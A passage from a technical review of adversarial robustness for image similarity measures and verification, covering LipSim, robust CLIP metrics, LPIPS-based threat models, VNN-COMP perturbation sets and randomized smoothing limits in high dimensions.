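Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, measured the first error for DreamSim. They altered only the reference image in each NIGHTS triplet, searching for the change that most reduced agreement with the human choice. DreamSim's score fell from 96.2% to 46.3% at an L2 radius of 0.5, and to 0.9% at a radius of 2. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a radius of 0.5 allows each colour value to change by an average of about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. A score near zero is much worse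 than guessing and means the attacker can choose the measure's answer on almost every triplet.

Another test used attacks aimed directly at the network's features, on 500 ImageNet photographs at an L2 radius of 1. The DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy should be near zero, but the average rose to about 0.6, which is typical of plainly different pictures.

Croce and colleagues showed the opposite error with a filter for sexually explicit images. The filter compares a new image with a stored collection and gives it the label of the most similar one. With DreamSim as the measure, it recognised 95.6% of explicit images. The team then altered those images within an L∞ radius of 8/255 to bring their features closer to those of harmless images, and the filter recognised only 5.4%, even though the attack didn't use the stored collection. Changes of this size are often visible,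 as Redgrave and Czajka's bird experiment showed, but the slightly grainy images are still explicit.

### LipSim

Ghazanfari and colleagues responded with LipSim, a measure whose network cannot change its output faster than its input. If f(x) is the feature list for image x, then

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

for every image x and every change δ. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. Each layer of the network has this property by design, so the entire chain has it too. A final step scales the feature list to length 1. That step keeps the property only if the list had length at least 1 beforehand, so LipSim declines to answer when it did not. This never happened on NIGHTS.

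With feature lists of length 1, the distance is d(x, y) = 1 − ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, where the angle brackets multiply the lists entry by entry and add up. Changing x by δ therefore changes the distance by

|⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(y)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ · ‖f(y)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

No attack with an L2 size of 0.1 can move a LipSim distance by more than 0.1.

The same reasoning gives a guarantee for two-way choices. Suppose LipSim correctly judges variation r to be closer to the reference x than variation w. Its lead is

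M = d(x, w) − d(x, r) = ⟨f(x), f(r) − f(w)⟩.

Altering the reference by δ can reduce this lead by at most ‖δ‖₂ · ‖f(r) − f(w)‖₂, so the choice stays the same for all changes smaller than

R = M / ‖f(r) − f(w)‖₂.

With a lead of 0.1 and variations whose features are 0.4 apart, the guaranteed radius is 0.25. Because f(x) has length 1, M can't exceed ‖f(r) − f(w)‖₂, so the guaranteed radius can't exceed 1.

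To give LipSim a good sense of similarity, Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained it to reproduce DreamSim's features on ImageNet, then adjusted it on NIGHTS with a hinge loss. DreamSim used a margin of 0.05 in that loss. Larger margins make LipSim's choices easier to certify but reduce its agreement with people:

| Margin in training | Agreement on unaltered images | Certified at L2 0.14 | Certified at L2 0.28 | Certified at L2 0.42 |
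|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

LipSim's agreement with human judgments is 11 to 13 points lower than DreamSim's, in exchange for certificates that cover only tiny changes. It looks much more robust under attack than its certificates guarantee. The version that scores 85.6% on unaltered images still scores 82.9% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 61.8% at a radius of 3. But scores under attack are only upper bounds on robustness, and LipSim's vary greatly with the attack used. At an L∞ radius of 0.03, Ghazanfari and colleagues report 75.3% under one standard attack and 15.2% under a stronger one. When Croce and colleagues retested LipSim at an L2 radius of 3, its best version scored 53.1%.

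### Robust measures from CLIP

Croce and colleagues tried to make the underlying network robust through adversarial training, without proving that it is robust. One of their methods starts with a copy of CLIP's image network. For each training image, an attack looks for the change within an L∞ radius of 4/255 that moves the copy's features furthest from the original network's features for the unaltered image. Training then adjusts the copy to reduce that distance. The method needs no labels or human judgments of similarity, and it keeps the features close to those of the original CLIP. A second method, which also uses ImageNet class names, usually produces greater robustness on the similarity tests.

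The table shows Croce and colleagues' measurements of agreement with human choices, in per cent. R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained LPIPS, and the LipSim row is for the version with a margin of 0.2. The CLIP rows all use the same kind of convolutional network.

| Measure | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, L∞ 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 3 | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
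| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 88.5 | 23.1 | 46.6 | 74.0 | 5.8 |
| CLIP, ordinary | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, robust without labels | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| The same, adjusted on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |
| CLIP, robust with class names, adjusted on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images somewhat, and the robust CLIP models do classify less accurately. But robust training improved their agreement with people on image similarity, even before any adjustment on NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses features that are meaningless to people and favours shape over texture. This would fit the finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on robust networks produce changes that people also respond to.

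The results are worse in the BAPPS columns, where even the best measure falls to about 30% under attack, well below guessing. The two versions of a BAPPS patch may differ only in the type of noise or the amount of blur, so a small change can reverse their ranking. These fine differences also matter most for a perturbation set of nearly invisible changes.

The BAPPS percentages here may not be comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because Croce and colleagues describe the task as having one correct answer per triplet. Scores also differ between recent papers. Ghazanfari and colleagues, who rounded the votes to a single answer, report 78.5% for DreamSim on BAPPS, compared with 73.1% in the table. Rounding may not explain the difference, since the two papers' LipSim scores are within about a point of each other.

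The explicit-image filter tests the measure on a task other than two-way choices. With the robust CLIP trained without labels, the filter recognised 92.2% of explicit images before the attack and 75.0% after. Adjusting this measure on NIGHTS raised its agreement there by almost five points, but reduced the filter's accuracy on harmless images from 88.6% to 78.4%. A high NIGHTS score can therefore partly reflect adaptation to that dataset.

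Croce and colleagues checked that running the attack for longer barely lowered the scores and that an attack using only queries did no better. These checks make a simple failure of the attack less likely, but they don't prove robustness. LipSim offers proof at small radii, and the robust CLIP measures offer much better agreement. Both express their robustness in pixel norms, but a small pixel-norm ball can still be a fair minimum test for a measure meant to replace pixel norms.

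### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is never negative, is zero only between identical inputs, is symmetric (d(x, y) = d(y, x)), and satisfies the triangle inequality,

d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y),

so that a detour through z is never shorter than the direct route. All the measures above are symmetric, but several can violate the triangle inequality.

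| Measure | Symmetric | Triangle inequality | Zero only for identical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel norms, including L0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 − SSIM | yes | no | yes |
| LPIPS as published | yes | no | not guaranteed |
| Square root of LPIPS | yes | yes | not guaranteed |
| DreamSim and LipSim | yes | no | not guaranteed |
| Square root of one minus the cosine | yes | yes | not guaranteed |

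Three plain grey images with values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 show that the distance 1 − SSIM violates the triangle inequality. It is 0.024 from the first image to the second and 0.016 from the second to the third, but 0.077 from the first to the third. DreamSim's formula violates the inequality too. If three feature vectors point in directions 0°, 60° and 120° in a plane, each step of 60° has a distance of 0.5, but the full 120° has a distance of 1.5.

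Taking the square root fixes both LPIPS and the cosine measures because it turns them into ordinary straight-line distances between feature lists, up to a constant factor. The square root preserves the order of distances, so agreement on two-way choices stays the same. Croce and colleagues define their measure with the square root for this reason.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the triangle inequality to certify, including under LPIPS, a classifier that gives an image the label of the nearest of several stored prototypes. Suppose the nearest prototype with the correct label is at distance a and the nearest one with a wrong label is at distance b. If the image moves by r, then by the triangle inequality the first distance is at most a + r and the second at least b − r. The label therefore stays correct as long as r is less than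 (b − a)/2. The proof also requires the distance to be symmetric, but it still holds if different images are at distance zero.

This argument fails for squared distances. If the correct prototype is at 0 on a line, the wrong one at 4 and the image at 1, the ordinary distances are 1 and 3. This gives a safe radius of 1, and moving the image to 2 produces a tie. The squared distances are 1 and 9, so the same formula would give a radius of 4, even though the move to 2 has a squared distance of only 1.

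Other proofs can use a weaker inequality. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe center smoothing, a method by Kumar and Goldstein that uses random sampling to certify how far a network's output can move. Its proof needs symmetry and the triangle inequality. With perceptual distances, it has to rely on an approximate triangle inequality, which makes the bounds very loose. LipSim's proof avoids this problem by working directly with the feature lists.

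*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) bases its distance on the lengths of paths between images. A path's length is the sum of the changes in a robust network's features along a series of generated images, and the method searches for a short path. The length of the shortest path satisfies the triangle inequality, since joining two paths gives another path. But finding it requires a separate optimisation for each pair of images, which would add a lot of computation to verification.

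Human judgments may not satisfy these rules. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that people's sense of similarity is not a metric, citing 1977 work by Tversky. If so, a measure that satisfies every rule will sometimes disagree with people.

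## Perturbation sets beyond the pixel norm

A better similarity measure helps with proofs only if a verifier can handle the perturbation set the measure defines. Verifiers handle two kinds of set well, boxes and polytopes. A box gives each input its own lower and upper limit, as an L∞ ball does. A polytope is defined by linear inequalities, which can also constrain several inputs jointly, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

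Boxes are easy to handle because every neuron starts with a weighted sum, and the range of a weighted sum over a box can be found without a search. For example, 2x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is at its lower limit and x₂ is at its upper limit, and largest when these are reversed. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the sum lies between −1 and 2. For a polytope, a standard linear-programming solver finds the smallest and largest values.

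*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for verifiers whose tasks take this form. Each task consists of a network, constraints on its inputs, and constraints that describe a wrong output. The verifier must either find an input that satisfies all the constraints or prove that none exists.

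### Why an LPIPS ball is not a box

If φ(x) is the list of scaled activations that LPIPS computes for image x, the images within distance ε of x are those with

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε.

This set is a ball in the space of activations, but a classifier takes pixels, and the corresponding set of pixel values can have almost any shape. Suppose an image has a single pixel x and the measure has a single feature, φ(x) = |x − 0.5|, which two ReLU neurons can compute. For x = 0.1 the feature is 0.4, and it stays within 0.1 of that value when x is between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1. The smallest interval that contains both pieces is the whole range from 0 to 1, so a proof over that interval would have to cover every possible image.

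One could instead give the verifier both the LPIPS network and the classifier. The competition's file format has supported nonlinear operations and several networks per task since 2026, so it can probably express this problem. Solving it would be much harder than verifying a classifier over a box, because the verifier would have to determine which pixel values are allowed while also computing what the classifier does with them.

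### The neural perceptual threat model

Attacks and training methods don't need a simple set, because they only have to find some bad images in it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) were therefore able to train classifiers against an LPIPS ball in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Their neural perceptual threat model, which describes what an attacker may do, allows any image x′ with ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε. It is meant to approximate the set of all changes that people can't see, so it leaves out visible changes that preserve the class, such as a sticker on a road sign. They use LPIPS without the channel weights learned from human choices, and in its square-root form, which obeys the triangle inequality.

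Their strongest attack replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It searches for the image x′ that maximises

(highest wrong score − correct score) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with the distance outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a misclassified image within the limit. Adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack, which follows a fixed schedule for λ and may overshoot the limit slightly. The features can come from a separate AlexNet or from the classifier itself, but using the classifier's own features means the measure changes during training.

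Laidlaw and colleagues tested the result on kinds of attack that the training had not used. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack changes colours. The "all four" column gives the percentage of images that the model still classifies correctly under every one of the four preceding attacks. The last column gives accuracy under an attack within the LPIPS ball of radius 0.5.

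| Training | Unaltered | L∞ 8/255 | L2 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Against L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Against the worst of the four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Against LPIPS, own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
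| Against LPIPS, AlexNet features | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The version with AlexNet features even beat a model trained specifically against the spatial attack, which scored 53.9%. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the best LPIPS-trained model kept 32.5% accuracy against five kinds of attack together, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. The gain was smaller over training on several attacks at once, which was at most 6.4 points behind on CIFAR-10 but took four times as long. That method required too much computation to run on the larger photographs.

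The gain probably arises because LPIPS puts different kinds of change on a similar scale. An L∞ ball would have to be very large to contain the spatial and recolouring attacks, whereas an LPIPS ball of moderate size contains most of them. Nearly every image that was vulnerable to the L2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack.

But the last column shows that the models are hardly robust on the LPIPS ball itself. Training against this very hard set made them more robust on easier sets, but no useful guarantee was possible on the LPIPS ball at this radius, because an attack had already fooled the models on at least 90% of the images.

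To test whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgments on whether two images, shown for a second each, were the same or different. The average LPIPS distance for each attack setting correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This strongly supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but gives weaker support for using it as a limit on single images, because averages over many images hide the ones where LPIPS is wrong.

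### Later tests of perceptual training

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. It divided a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack alone. A score of 100 means that the model is as accurate as the network trained for the attack.

The model with the best average score over the 180 attacks, 67.8, had trained on three pixel norms together. The LPIPS-trained models scored slightly lower, placing between fourth and sixth. When only each model's worst attack counted, they took the top two places, but with scores of 3.3 and 3.0, so every model did worse than random guessing.

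Elastic attacks, which stretch the image as if it were rubber, were among the hardest to resist. Longer training against LPIPS improved the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and Dai and colleagues traced the decline to elastic attacks. So the LPIPS ball generalises to many changes but apparently misses at least one important family.

The top-ranked model came from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), whose method penalizes the network during training when its features vary widely within the perturbation set. According to *Position* (2024), stronger penalties of this kind improve robustness to unforeseen attacks but reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The top-ranked model labelled only 72.5% of unaltered images correctly.

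*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, 2025) proposes a function called Projected Displacement to separate image changes that preserve the true label from those that alter it. The function is meant to avoid neural perceptual distances, which attacks can fool.

### A certificate in the measure's own feature space

The awkward shape of the LPIPS ball doesn't matter for the nearest-prototype classifiers of Voráček and Hein, which compare φ(x) with prototypes in feature space. These prototypes need not correspond to any image. The classifier and the measure therefore share the same space, and the perturbation set is a round ball in it.

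In a space with straight-line distances, one can do better than the certificate from the triangle inequality. The points equally far from a correct prototype w and a wrong prototype v form a flat boundary, and the distance from z = φ(x) to that boundary is

(‖z − v‖² − ‖z − w‖²) / (2‖w − v‖).

For w = (0, 0), v = (4, 0) and z = (1, 3), the triangle inequality guarantees a radius of 0.54, while the formula gives 1. With many prototypes, one can fix the nearest correct prototype and take the smallest radius over all the wrong prototypes.

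Voráček and Hein enlarge the guaranteed radius further by using two facts about the features. AlexNet's activations are never negative, and LPIPS scales them to a fixed length at each position in the image. A feature list without both properties can't come from an image, so the proof doesn't need to cover it. Ideally the proof would cover only the lists that images can produce, but Voráček and Hein consider that computationally intractable. The certificate is still sound because it covers all of those lists, along with some that no image can produce.

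On CIFAR-10, this classifier labels 80.3% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 40.5% under LPIPS. The attack by Laidlaw and colleagues reduces its accuracy to 70.3%, so its true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%. Voráček and Hein compare the certified 40.5% with the 9.8% in the table above. The margin is impressive because 40.5% is a proven lower bound and 9.8% is only an upper bound.

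The classifier is much less robust to pixel attacks. Its accuracy falls to 49%, 23% and 2% at L∞ radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and to zero at 8/255. The certificates are valid, so whenever an attack succeeded on a certified image, the altered image must have been outside the certified LPIPS ball. Changes of at most 8/255 per value therefore moved AlexNet's features further than the certified radius. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, only 5% of the images were still classified correctly, so even this small pixel ball reaches outside most of the certified LPIPS balls. The LPIPS ball excludes images that hardly differ from the original because AlexNet, the network used to compute the distance, is itself easy to fool.

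The method also restricts the choice of classifier. It gives no certificate for an ordinary network that works from pixels, and its accuracy depends on AlexNet's features. An earlier prototype classifier that used plain L2 distances between pixels reached only 48.6% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

### Three sets from the 2026 competition

Another approach defines the perturbation set by the cause of the change. When a camera turns, thousands of pixels change, but a single number, the angle, determines all of them. Ladner and colleagues describe several benchmarks that use such sets and convert them into boxes in three different ways.

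The MetaRoom benchmark tests robustness to camera motion in small convolutional networks that sort images of indoor objects into 20 classes. It uses a very dense three-dimensional scan of each scene, from which the image at any camera position can be computed. For a small movement forwards or backwards, or a small turn, the benchmark gives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. These limits form a box over the 5,376 numbers of a 32-by-56 colour image, and the verifier has to prove that the label stays the same throughout the box.

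The proof covers a real physical change, which no pixel norm does, but the change is very small, typically limited to 0.00001 metres for a movement and 0.00025 degrees for a turn, in either direction from the starting position. Covering one whole degree would take 2,000 such proofs per image. The box is also far larger than the set of real views, because it allows each pixel to vary independently, whereas the pixels change together when a camera turns. With larger movements, each pixel near the edge of an object would range from the object's colour to the background's, which is probably one reason the limits are so small.

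The construction assumes that the scan is accurate, the lighting stays the same, and nothing else in the room moves. It also assumes that the recorded limits enclose every view in between.

**Rephrased sentences in safeNLP.** The networks in the safeNLP benchmark are filters for chatbots. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, because EU law requires an honest answer, and another works on medical queries. Sentences have no natural distance like the one for pixels, so the designers start with examples. They vary each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turns each version into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (30 in this benchmark). The perturbation set is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the versions.

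The verifier then proves that a small network with 128 hidden neurons gives every point in the box the right label. This is a modest task by current standards, with a time limit of 20 seconds. The proof starts at the embedding, so it doesn't show whether Sentence-BERT puts a new rephrasing inside the box, and the guarantee doesn't apply to rephrasings that land outside.

The box may also include points that don't belong in it. If two versions have embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which might be the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning or of no sentence at all. The construction therefore assumes that Vicuna preserved the meaning, that the examples are varied enough, and that every point in the box shares that meaning.

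The cGAN benchmark uses a generative adversarial network, which pairs a generator that produces images with a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four values that control the surroundings. The discriminator also uses the image to estimate the distance. The verifier treats the two networks as one and has to prove that, for small ranges of the five inputs, the estimated distance stays within a slightly larger range around the requested distance.

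The generator has five inputs, far fewer than the thousands of values in an image, and every point in the input box corresponds to an image it produces. But the verifier must also analyse the generator's computations, and the networks have up to 68 million parameters. The proof shows that the generator and the discriminator agree, so it would still hold if both were wrong in the same way, for example by treating a vehicle at 20 metres as one at 30. Applying the result to real roads requires assuming that the generator draws distances correctly and that its five inputs capture the variation that matters.

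### Limits measured on people

Experiments with people can directly set the limit on perturbations. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu and others, 2022) uses such experiments to define its requirement: if people still recognise the object after a change and give the same answer, the model's answer must not change either.

To set a limit for blur, one would show people increasingly blurred photographs, find the strength at which their accuracy begins to fall, and require the model to handle blur up to that strength. Laidlaw and colleagues also used human judgments to choose limits for different attacks, but they matched the attacks by visibility. A limit based on recognition allows much larger changes, because people notice fog in a photograph long before it stops them recognising the car.

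Robustness is easy to verify on some of these sets. Brightening adds the same amount t to every pixel, and one can model blur as a mixture (1 − t)x + t·B(x) of the original image x and a fully blurred copy B(x). Each pixel is then a linear function of t, so adding one layer in front of the classifier gives a network whose only input is t, which ranges over an interval. Rotation is harder because pixel values don't depend linearly on the angle.

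The limit is an average. At a strength of blur where most people recognise most objects, a small or dark object may already have disappeared, and to meet the requirement the model would have to see something that people can't. Experiments also usually test one kind of change at a time, so they provide little evidence about fog and blur together. Unlike an attack, they don't search for the worst case.

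*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2024) summarises about 370 papers published up to mid-2022, only a minority of which involved human participants.

### Comparing the options

| Perturbation set | Fidelity to human judgment | Ease of proof | Other learned models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-norm ball | Good at very small radii, poor at large ones | Easy to describe, especially L∞ | None |
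| LPIPS ball, ordinary classifier | Good on average, poor under attack | Very hard, so results rest on attacks | LPIPS network |
| LPIPS ball, prototype classifier | The same | Easy | LPIPS network, which is also part of the classifier |
| Camera motion | Good for tiny movements, but the box adds impossible views | Easy to describe, but loose for larger movements | None, but needs a scan |
| Box around rephrased sentences | Depends on the examples | Easy, with a small network | Embedding model and rephrasing model |
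| Inputs of an image generator | Depends on the generator | Few inputs, but a larger network | Generator |
| Limits measured on people | Direct, for the changes tested | Easy if pixels change linearly, harder otherwise | None |

When a formula describes the change, as with brightness, blur or camera position, there is little reason to use another learned model to define the perturbation set, and human experiments can set the limit on the size of the change. But nobody has a formula for all the ways of asking whether one is talking to a machine, or for everything a road can look like. In these cases, a learned model may be the only practical option.

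### Does a generator only move the problem?

One objection to generators and embeddings is that they add a second untrustworthy network. Someone who doubts that a classifier handles unusual images has the same reason to doubt that a generator produces them.

LinearizeNN, another of the competition's benchmarks, illustrates the concern. Its controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator replaces the camera, so the verifier analyzes a function of only four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers for the appearance of the scene. A proof then covers whole ranges of positions, which matters much more for safety than small pixel changes to one photograph. But it can't cover a wet runway or a low sun unless the two appearance numbers can produce them.

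Defenders of generators can answer that every proof rests on a description of the world. Proofs that use pixel norms assume, less visibly, that all images in a ball look alike, and this assumption failed badly for MNIST digits at a radius of 0.4. A generator makes the assumption explicit, so people can test it separately. With five inputs and ten settings for each, a generator produces 100,000 images, and people could inspect a sample of them. This is a fair reply, but inspecting a sample gives only statistical evidence, which can't support a guarantee as strong as the proof that builds on it. The generator may also produce faulty images between the settings tested.

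LipSim, by Ghazanfari and colleagues, uses a network whose features change no more than the image itself does in L2 distance. If a prototype classifier used such features, every certified radius in feature space would give an L2 guarantee of at least the same radius in pixel space. This would remove the weakness that pixel attacks exposed in the LPIPS classifier, where imperceptible changes moved images outside the certified ball, but it would not show that images inside the ball look alike to people.

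The objection is also weaker when verification fails. If a verifier finds a generated image that a classifier gets wrong, a person can look at the image and decide whether the error is real, however trustworthy the generator is in general. Counterexamples from boxes can be harder to check this way. One from MetaRoom may be a view that no camera could take, and one from safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

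## Measuring robustness through queries alone

The proofs over boxes and polytopes need the network's weights. Someone who can only send inputs and read answers can still search for failures, estimate how often the model fails under random changes, and certify a modified version of the model.

A verifier described as "model-agnostic" may still need the model's weights. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) uses the term for guarantees that don't depend on how the network was trained, but its method reads every weight.

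In a query attack, the attacker changes the input and uses the service's answer to choose the next change. If the service returns scores, the attacker can keep changes that lower the score of the correct class. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from a misclassified image and move towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. Any misclassified image found this way gives an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, and anyone can confirm the misclassification with one more query.

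### Failure rates under random changes

Suppose a model fails on a share q of the images in a perturbation set when someone picks them at random. The chance that n independent samples contain no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were larger than 1 − α^(1/n), this chance would be below α. After n samples without a failure, one can therefore say with confidence 1 − α that

q ≤ 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α)/n.

For 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence (α = 0.001), the bound is 0.00069, or about 0.07%. Using ten times as many samples reduces it by a factor of ten.

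The calculation assumes nothing about the model, so it also works for a language model behind an interface. If 10,000 random rephrasings of a question all get an acceptable answer, the failure rate for that way of rephrasing is at most about 0.07%, with the same confidence. The samples must be independent, the provider must not change the model during the test, and the answers must be judged correctly.

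The bound limits how much of the set can fail, but it doesn't rule out a failure. In an image with thousands of values, failures can be very close to the original and still make up a tiny fraction of the set. Suppose the boundary to another label is flat and lies at an L2 distance of 1 from a 32-by-32 colour image. An attack can cross it with a change just over 1 in length, made straight towards the boundary. A random change of length 5 is spread over 3,072 directions, and its component towards the boundary is typically about 5/√3072 = 0.09. Fewer than one such change in 10²⁸ crosses the boundary, so random sampling would find no failures even at five times the distance at which the attack succeeds.

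Sampling reveals more when a single number determines the change to the input, as with brightness. After testing ten thousand evenly spaced brightness levels, we could miss a failure only in the tiny gaps between them. Proving that no failures exist would still require a limit on how fast the model's answers can change within a gap.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains such a limit by replacing the model with a vote. Given a classifier f and a noise level σ, the smoothed classifier g labels an image x with whatever label f returns most often on noisy copies of x. Each copy adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move x without changing the vote. They certify an image as follows:

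1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent label.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound p on the label's true probability, valid with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, certify the L2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, a noise level of 0.5 and a bound of 0.9 give a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

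The proof looks for the worst classifier that is consistent with p. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. The vote suffers most if f gives its other answers exactly where the new cloud gains the most weight. These points lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this worst case, the probability of the original label after the move is

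Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The label's probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, a move of 0.3 can lower the probability from 90% to no less than 75%, and a move of 0.64 can lower it to no less than 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the label probabilities alone.

At the time, the method was the only certified defence that could certify classifiers on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images and ran the certification on a sample of 500 test photographs. The table gives the best certified accuracy at each L2 radius, and its last column converts the radius to L∞ for 224-by-224 colour images.

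| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Equivalent L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

### The limit in high dimensions

An L∞ change of size ε alters each of an image's d values by at most ε, so its L2 size is at most ε√d. An L2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every L∞ change up to R/√d. For the radius of 0.64, this L∞ limit is about 2.9/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, but only 0.42/255 on a 224-by-224 colour image, where d is 150,528. If the image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, the smallest possible change is 1/255, so the L∞ certificate on the larger image covers only the original image.

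Other kinds of noise can't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Adding ε to every value raises the total by εd, while independent noise typically changes it by only σ√d. The attacker therefore wins once ε is much larger than σ/√d. A certificate that assumes nothing about the classifier has to allow for this one. For noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution, the L∞ radius can't exceed

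(σ / (2√2 · √d)) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is 5.1/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.73/255 for the larger image. At the same noise level, a different distribution could thus raise the Gaussian radius by a factor of at most 1.7.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, removed the restriction to independent noise and showed that to certify a fixed L∞ radius for every possible classifier, the variance of the noise in 99% of the pixel values must grow in proportion to d. Since pixel values have a fixed range, they argue, the noise will eventually obscure the image. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, regard this as only indirect evidence, because it doesn't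 directly limit the accuracy that smoothing can certify. They prove a direct limit: when d is large, no smoothing scheme that uses only label probabilities can certify useful accuracy beyond an L∞ radius of order 1/√d, even if the noise distribution varies from image to image.

For photographs, the decline may be milder than these formulas imply because larger images tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image and reduces the noise to a quarter. If the smaller image is still clear enough to classify, σ can be four times as large on the bigger one, which cancels the fourfold increase in √d. The extent of this benefit depends on how much fine detail the classifier needs. In the ImageNet results above, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy by 23 points.

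L2 certificates don't shrink in this way if σ stays the same. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the L2 radius that contains a factor of 1/√d, and concludes that the radius shrinks as d grows. But the bound also contains the typical length of the noise, which grows with √d for Gaussian noise. With σ = 0.5 and a label probability of 0.9, the bound is about 2.5 for both image sizes.

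*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) identifies double sampling, which collects label probabilities under a second noise distribution, as a possible way around the limits. It adds that researchers have done much more theoretical work on the problem than work on solving it.

### A certificate for a different model

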